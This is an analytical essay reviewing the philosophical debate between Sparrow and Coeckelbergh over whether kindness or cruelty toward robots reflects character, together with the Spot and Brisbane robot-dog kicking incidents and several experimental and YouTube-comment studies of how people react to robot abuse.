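In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) agrees that mistreating a robot can reflect badly on a person, but rejects the asymmetry between cruelty and kindness. He suggests that if people are slower to praise kindness than to condemn cruelty, perhaps they should praise it more.

Coeckelbergh argues that vice needs knowledge of the world just as virtue does. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know how to do harm and why it is bad. Sparrow could answer that this knowledge falls well short of wisdom, and that ignorance doesn't stop someone from being a bully. But the objection can go further than Coeckelbergh takes it. People who kick robots usually know that they can't hurt them. If that knowledge stops patting from being kindness, it is hard to see why it doesn't stop kicking from being cruelty. Sparrow can say that the kicker enjoys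 imagining pain, but the owner who pats the robot may equally enjoy imagining a contented dog, and Sparrow accepts that such "kindness" is some evidence of a kind disposition. The difference between the two is then one of degree, which is less than Sparrow claims.

Coeckelbergh's next argument is less successful. He suggests that people could practise kindness on robots, as pilots train in a simulator, in order to be kind to humans later. But Sparrow leaves open that someone could become kind this way, and denies only that the practice is itself kindness. The suggestion also relies on the disputed premise about habits, because if gentleness with robots carries over to people, roughness presumably does too.

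Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow's view of virtue requires too many true beliefs. A person might wrongly think that a remote-controlled robot is intelligent while knowing that it is a machine. If one such mistake ruled out virtue, hardly anyone could be kind to animals, since most people have some false belief about them. Sparrow can reply that only the belief that the creature can benefit matters. But that brings back the question of what the robot is, which virtue ethics had seemed to avoid. Coeckelbergh, who favours the relational approach, considers this a serious fault. Sparrow needn't worry much about it, because he is confident that present-day robots feel nothing.

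Sparrow regretted that he had not run an experiment to see how many people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) have since run one, reported in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They gave 146 adults in the United States short descriptions of people treating robots well or badly, and found that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. Answers to the three questions about whether an act was permissible were not very consistent with one another, so the study needs repeating. It casts doubt on Sparrow's impression that his intuitions are "reasonably widely shared", but not on his claim that people ought to judge as he does.

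### The engineers' reasons

Coeckelbergh mentions that the Boston Dynamics employees kicked the robot to test its stability, but neither he nor Sparrow works out what this means for the charge of cruelty. On Sparrow's view, whether the kick was cruel depends on what it expressed, so a legitimate purpose matters because it offers an explanation other than cruelty. A vet who hurts a dog while setting its leg isn't showing cruelty. The employees wanted to find out whether Spot would stay up and to show viewers that it could, and people with those aims would be expected to shove it hard.

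Having a purpose doesn't justify every method. The philosopher Michael Cholbi notes that Kant opposed painful experiments on animals "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach the same end without them. Boston Dynamics could have tested Spot with a swinging weight, which would also have been easier to repeat exactly. A gentler method would spare an animal pain, but a gentler-looking test of Spot would only have spared viewers discomfort, so the company can be accused of tactlessness at most.

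The employees' smiles could matter more than the purpose of the kicks, because someone with a good excuse for kicking a robot can still enjoy it for the wrong reasons. The smiles that CNNMoney reported came as the robot regained its balance, which counts in the employees' favour, since a cruel person would want the victim to suffer and be disappointed to see it recover. A kick in anger after a failed test would be harder to defend. A reader of the electronics site Hackaday made the same distinction in a comment on a 2017 essay, writing that the company's kicks evoked no emotion because they were tests, but might have done if somebody had attacked the machines in anger.

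In his own version of virtue ethics, Coeckelbergh follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in arguing that people learn virtues and vices within shared practices, so a child who kicks a robot may have picked up the behaviour at home, at school or at a football club. For Spot, this means examining the laboratory's practices as well as the man who kicks. Pushing legged robots is an established way to find their faults, and a laboratory that does it to build better ones is meeting the standards of its trade. The laboratory would be more open to criticism if the roughness spread to how the staff treated each other, but the video gives no sign of that. A study of engineers who shove robots as part of their job would test the cruel habits argument better than another study of gamers.

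Having an audience changes little about what the kick expressed, but it matters to the argument about cruel habits, because people who only watch could also pick up such habits. The Hackaday essay argues that the wrong lies in this effect on viewers. Its author was showing visitors a home-made BB-8, the ball-shaped robot from *Star Wars*, when a little girl put her foot on it and pushed. The author suspected that she had learned this from Boston Dynamics' videos, and worried that she might go on to kick pets or classmates. A commenter thought she might just be a normal child who needed no video to give her the idea, and either explanation could be true of this girl.

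### The robot dog in Brisbane

In January 2023, a young woman in Brisbane, Australia, kicked a robot dog for no engineering purpose. According to VICE's *$15,000 Robot Dog Walks 30 Seconds on Brisbane Street*, an engineer named Mark Trueno had taken his robot dog, Stampy, to a rowdy nightlife district on a Saturday night to test how well it could avoid obstacles and map its surroundings. The woman kicked it in the head, then kicked it again 45 minutes later. Trueno estimated the damage at about $2,500 and supposed she had thought it was funny. She told him she had almost broken a toe and offered to pay. He had promised $500 for information about the culprit, and now wanted the money to go to a shelter for "actually abused animals".

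Sparrow discussed the incident within days in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, published in Monash Lens. He again set the cruel habits argument aside and recommended Aristotle's question, "What sort of person would do that?" He was lenient towards the woman, calling her impulse "quintessentially human". He mentioned that the Russian military reportedly used the same model, and suggested that some hostility towards robots that spy on and police people may be a sign of a healthy democracy. He concluded that thinking about character might be a reason to control one's temper with machines, or to give "the boot" to military and police robots on public streets.

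On this account, the same kick could express contempt for dogs or distrust of surveillance, depending on what the kicker takes the robot to represent. Judging someone's character from a short video is therefore risky, because viewers tend to assume that the kicker sees the robot as they do. A simpler objection is enough in the Brisbane case, since the woman damaged someone else's property for no good reason. The Boston Dynamics employees had a reason, and their company owned the robot. Her kicks deserve more criticism than theirs because they wronged Trueno, not because they wronged Stampy. Trueno thought that Stampy had barely moved and had done "pretty well".

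## How viewers respond to robots being kicked: studies from 2020 to 2026

Psychologists were measuring how people react to the mistreatment of robots before the Spot video came out. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed volunteers one video of a person being friendly to Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and another of a person "torturing" it. The volunteers showed more physiological arousal during the torture video, felt worse after it and expressed concern for the robot. Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference. Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reported that 40 people took part. In a follow-up, 14 people watched similar videos in a brain scanner, and abuse of a human caused more concern than abuse of the robot. These results may not apply to Spot, which only staggered when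 kicked, whereas Pleo cried and made choking noises when hurt.

### Spot, Atlas and a vacuum cleaner

Küster and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the 2015 episode. They recruited 160 people online, paid them £1 each, and showed each of them one of five YouTube videos. Four showed Spot or Atlas, either unharmed or "harmed" by a man. The fifth showed an unharmed Roomba, a household robot vacuum cleaner.

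The viewers then rated the robot's capacity for pain, its consciousness, its "experience" (such as feelings, desires and fear) and its "agency" (planning, remembering, communicating). These ratings measure what psychologists call mind perception, which is how far observers attribute feeling, thought and intention to something, whether or not it has them. They also rated how much compassion and protection the robot deserved. Those who had seen a robot harmed rated how wrong the man's behaviour was.

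Küster and colleagues expected viewers to attribute more of a mind to the robots when they were harmed, as earlier experiments had found for robots, corpses and patients in a vegetative state. The usual explanation is that people who see someone inflict harm assume there must be a mind to suffer it. The researchers found no such effect, and viewers rated Spot as more conscious when it was unharmed. Viewers hardly credited either robot with pain, giving Spot an average of 1.75 and Atlas 1.50 on a scale from 1 to 7.

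Their sympathy followed a different pattern. Viewers thought that harmed Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than unharmed Atlas or harmed Spot. Harm made no detectable difference for Spot. Viewers also judged harming Atlas to be more wrong than harming Spot, with average ratings of 3.13 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"). The rating for Spot was almost neutral, since the midpoint of the scale is 4.

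The evidence for a difference in wrongness is weak. Only about 65 people rated wrongness, and the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none) was .048, just under the conventional threshold of .05. It rose to .060 when the researchers took viewers' gender into account.

Küster and colleagues open their paper with the 2015 kick, but the web address they give for their clip of Spot being harmed is that of "Testing Robustness", the 2018 video in which a man with a hockey stick tries to stop SpotMini from opening a door. So the people who rated that clip saw a smaller robot that was not kicked.

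The clip of unharmed Spot also showed a robot opening a door and was probably "Hey Buddy, Can You Give Me a Hand?", which Boston Dynamics released a week before "Testing Robustness". Fox News described one SpotMini waiting at a door until another opened it with its arm and let the first through. It called the helper "polite". Meyer (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ Latest Scary Robot Opens Doors for Its Friends*, joked that people could no longer count on doors to protect them from robot overlords.

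Küster and colleagues suggest that viewers rated unharmed Spot as more conscious than Atlas because opening a door is unexpectedly human-like. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why harmed Spot scored lower, since that robot also got through its door (Crowe 2018, *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*). If the unharmed clip was "Hey Buddy", it also showed one robot apparently helping another. Viewers may have taken this as a sign of consciousness, in which case the lower score for harmed Spot has little to do with harm.

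In its description of "Testing Robustness", which Guizzo reprinted in *Video Friday*, Boston Dynamics says a person drove the robot to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and gave it a "GO" command. This makes the robot sound less independent than it looks in the video. The participants probably never read this description, because the researchers embedded the video in a questionnaire.

The comparison between Atlas and Spot has a similar weakness. The man shoves Atlas, but he spends much of the SpotMini clip obstructing the robot's task. People might judge shoving more harshly than obstruction, regardless of the robot.

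The researchers included the Roomba to test whether seeing advanced robots changes people's attitudes to robots and artificial intelligence in general. For this comparison, they combined the viewers of harmed and unharmed robots. On a nine-point scale of discomfort with robots, people who had watched Spot averaged 4.64, compared with 4.22 for Atlas and 3.13 for the Roomba. But the Spot viewers were also more hopeful about AI than the Roomba viewers. Comments from 2015 showed the same mixture of unease and admiration.

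### Sympathy without consciousness

Viewers thought Atlas deserved more protection than Spot when the robots were harmed, although they rated Spot as more conscious overall. Küster, Gunkel and their co-author think this lends credibility to the relational approach, which Gunkel has long defended.

The result supports the claim that viewers' sympathy doesn't simply follow their beliefs about consciousness. Someone who thinks that moral standing requires sentience can accept this and reply that people are sometimes sentimental about machines. People might also want to protect a robot because they dislike the man with the stick or hate to see expensive equipment damaged. The questionnaire covered whether the robot deserved protection, but not why. To conclude that robots are owed protection, one would also have to show that people's sympathies are correct or that they create moral standing,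 and philosophers disagree about this.

The finding is indirect even as evidence about viewers, because different people watched each robot. A better test would check whether, among people who watched the same clip, those who thought the robot more conscious also wanted more protection for it.

### The same abuse of a human and a robot

A rating like 3.91 is hard to interpret without knowing how people would rate the same treatment of a human. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, made that comparison using a parody of Boston Dynamics' films that the video company Corridor Digital published in June 2019. In the parody, people kick an Atlas robot, snatch its box away with a hockey stick and eventually shoot it, until it turns on them. A human actor had played the robot, and the company had replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas. Corridor Digital gave the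 researchers both versions, so they had footage of identical abuse with a human victim and with a robot victim.

The researchers recruited 166 people and excluded 39 who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before. Of the remaining 127, 59 watched a human being abused and 68 watched a robot being abused. Each person rated 14 clips on a seven-point scale, where 1 means "forbidden", 2 "unacceptable" and 3 "frowned upon". The average rating was 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, not a significant difference.

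Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that people could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of a point stricter about abusing the robot to about a third of a point more lenient. With all 166 participants included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the p-value was .076. People may therefore be slightly more tolerant of abusing a robot, but these viewers were far from indifferent to it.

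The human version may have made reactions to the two victims look more alike than they are. Its victim was an actor who moved stiffly so that the company could turn him into a robot on screen. Of the 34 people who found the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version. The researchers excluded those people, but others may have had milder doubts, and anyone who suspected that the man was acting would probably have judged his abusers less harshly.

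The participants then watched two clips of the victim fighting back. They judged the robot more harshly, rating its retaliation 2.99 and the human's 3.74, although the movements were identical. They saw the robot's response as more abusive, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in ratings. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves, which resembles a common view of animals.

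They also argue that people condemned the abuse of the robot because they saw it as humanlike. They reason that if people had been condemning violence itself, they should also have judged the retaliation the same way whoever carried it out. But someone can object to bullying whoever the victim is and still be alarmed by a violent robot. The researchers themselves mention the familiar story of robots rising up against their masters, which the revenge jokes about Spot also relied on.

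### One experiment in two papers

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appear to analyse the same experiment. Both report 201 participants, including 107 men and 93 women, with an average age of 43.60 and an average anger score of 3.77. Some of the quoted remarks are also identical. The 2026 paper cites the 2025 one as previous research consistent with its findings, which a reader could easily mistake for a replication.

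Each participant watched one of three clips, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged "Spider" robot one by one. In the other two, people kick and push a robot until it falls. One shows a two-legged robot called "Two-Foot" and the other shows a robot made by Unitree.

In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues describe the Unitree robot inconsistently, calling it "fully humanoid" in their methods but "animal-like" and "four-legged" when they report what people said about it. The 2026 paper identifies it as the Unitree G1, a humanoid. That is almost certainly right, because one participant who had watched it wrote about a toaster that "now resembles a human being". So the experiment doesn't include a robot dog, even though some viewers compared what they saw to cruelty to animals.

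Viewers reported more anger about Two-Foot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about Spider (3.04). Yang and colleagues also used webcams to detect brief expressions of anger on viewers' faces, and found more for Two-Foot than for either of the other robots. They connect this with the uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human things unsettle people, because viewers had also found Two-Foot the eeriest. However, these expressions were rare, averaging 0.16 per person, so a few expressive viewers could have produced the difference.

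Yang and colleagues attribute the difference in reported anger to how human the robots seemed, but the behaviour of the people in the clips could explain it just as well. The people who attacked Two-Foot and the humanoid were laughing, while the person dismantling Spider worked methodically. Several viewers took the dismantling for a test, including one who wrote, "It's a machine, so it was probably a test". If viewers are angrier at people who seem to enjoy themselves than at people who seem to be testing something, the robot's shape may matter less than the researchers think.

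Many remarks about Two-Foot and the humanoid concerned the abusers' character. One participant asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another thought that someone who wants to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people as well. These participants came up with versions of the arguments from character and cruel habits on their own. That shows the arguments have popular appeal, but it isn't evidence that robot abusers go on to mistreat people.

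Opinions on legal protection varied with the robot. Most viewers of Spider thought property law was enough. Among viewers of the more humanlike robots, some wanted protections like those for animals, while others found the idea ridiculous.

In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues also divided the participants by "progressivism", a score that is higher for people who put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Among the 68 low scorers who had watched Two-Foot or the humanoid, about 40% supported some legal protection and about 60% opposed it. High scorers who had watched the same robots tended to support protection only if robots became sentient or joined households as family members.

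### A hundred thousand YouTube comments

Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, studied YouTube comments that people had written without being prompted by researchers. They searched for phrases such as "robot abuse" and "robot kicked" and collected 13 videos. They dropped one that had few comments and analysed 103,413 comments from the other 12, on robots that were humanoid, animal-like or shaped like delivery carts.

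One of the videos was a news clip of the Spot kick from 11 February 2015, but it supplied only 305 comments, about 0.3% of the total. The sample did not include Boston Dynamics' own upload. "Testing Robustness" supplied 16,018 of the 17,394 comments on animal-like robots, so the results for that group again mostly reflect responses to the video with the hockey stick and the door.

Six computer models labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative. One scores words from a list, two are language models specialised in tweets, and three are small general-purpose LLMs. All six agreed on only 27,427 comments, just over a quarter. Two human annotators labelled 900 of the comments and agreed on about 76% of them, which suggests that people find the task difficult too.

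The researchers told the large language models to label comments negative if they expressed pity for the robot or anger at its abuser, or joked about robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge. The simpler models usually labelled references to science fiction neutral, so none appear among the negative comments on which all six models agreed. As a result, pity looks more dominant in that group than in the comment sections themselves.

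Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' wellbeing. Negative comments predominate among the 27,427, and the most common phrases in them express sympathy. But the word sequence "feel bad robot" occurs 59 times in 4,725 comments on animal-like robots and 289 times in 16,313 on humanoids, which is less than 2% in each case. People can express pity in many other ways, so the true share of comments expressing it is surely higher. Counting negative comments isn't enough to determine how much higher, since a comment may also be negative because its writer is afraid of robots.

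The type of robot made almost no difference to the labels. The researchers measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and got values between 0.032 and 0.085. They write that their test gave no evidence of an influence. The differences were in fact statistically significant, but they were trivial in size, and with tens of thousands of comments even a trivial difference is significant.

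This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which a robot's form appeared to matter. One possible reason is that three labels can't distinguish mild pity from fury. Another is that the robots weren't the only difference between the videos. Several of the delivery robots had names, and the phrase "poor Austin" appears 224 times in comments about one of them. Darling's experiments had suggested that a name makes people more reluctant to hurt a robot. The man filming the delivery robots was also following them down the street and insulting them, whereas Boston Dynamics was demonstrating its own machines. Viewers may have felt as much sympathy for a plain-looking robot because of its name and the man's behavior as they felt for a humanoid because of its shape.

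### What comments and short clips leave out

The news clip of the kick had about 485,000 views when Tolj and colleagues collected their data in 2025, or roughly 1,600 views per comment. Viewers who felt nothing much had little reason to comment. Those who commented may have followed the tone of earlier comments or exaggerated for effect. The comments are good evidence of the kinds of reaction people had, but they can't show what proportion of viewers felt sorry for Spot.

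The experiments avoid this problem by asking every participant the same questions. But asking people how wrong an act was invites a moral judgement they might not have made while scrolling past the video. The researchers also asked their questions right after a short clip, so they couldn't tell whether the feelings lasted or affected how participants later treated robots, animals or other people.

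None of these experiments used footage of the 2015 kick, and none varied the reason given for the abuse while keeping the film the same. Researchers could easily do both by showing everyone the same half-minute of Spot and telling only half of them that the man was testing its balance.
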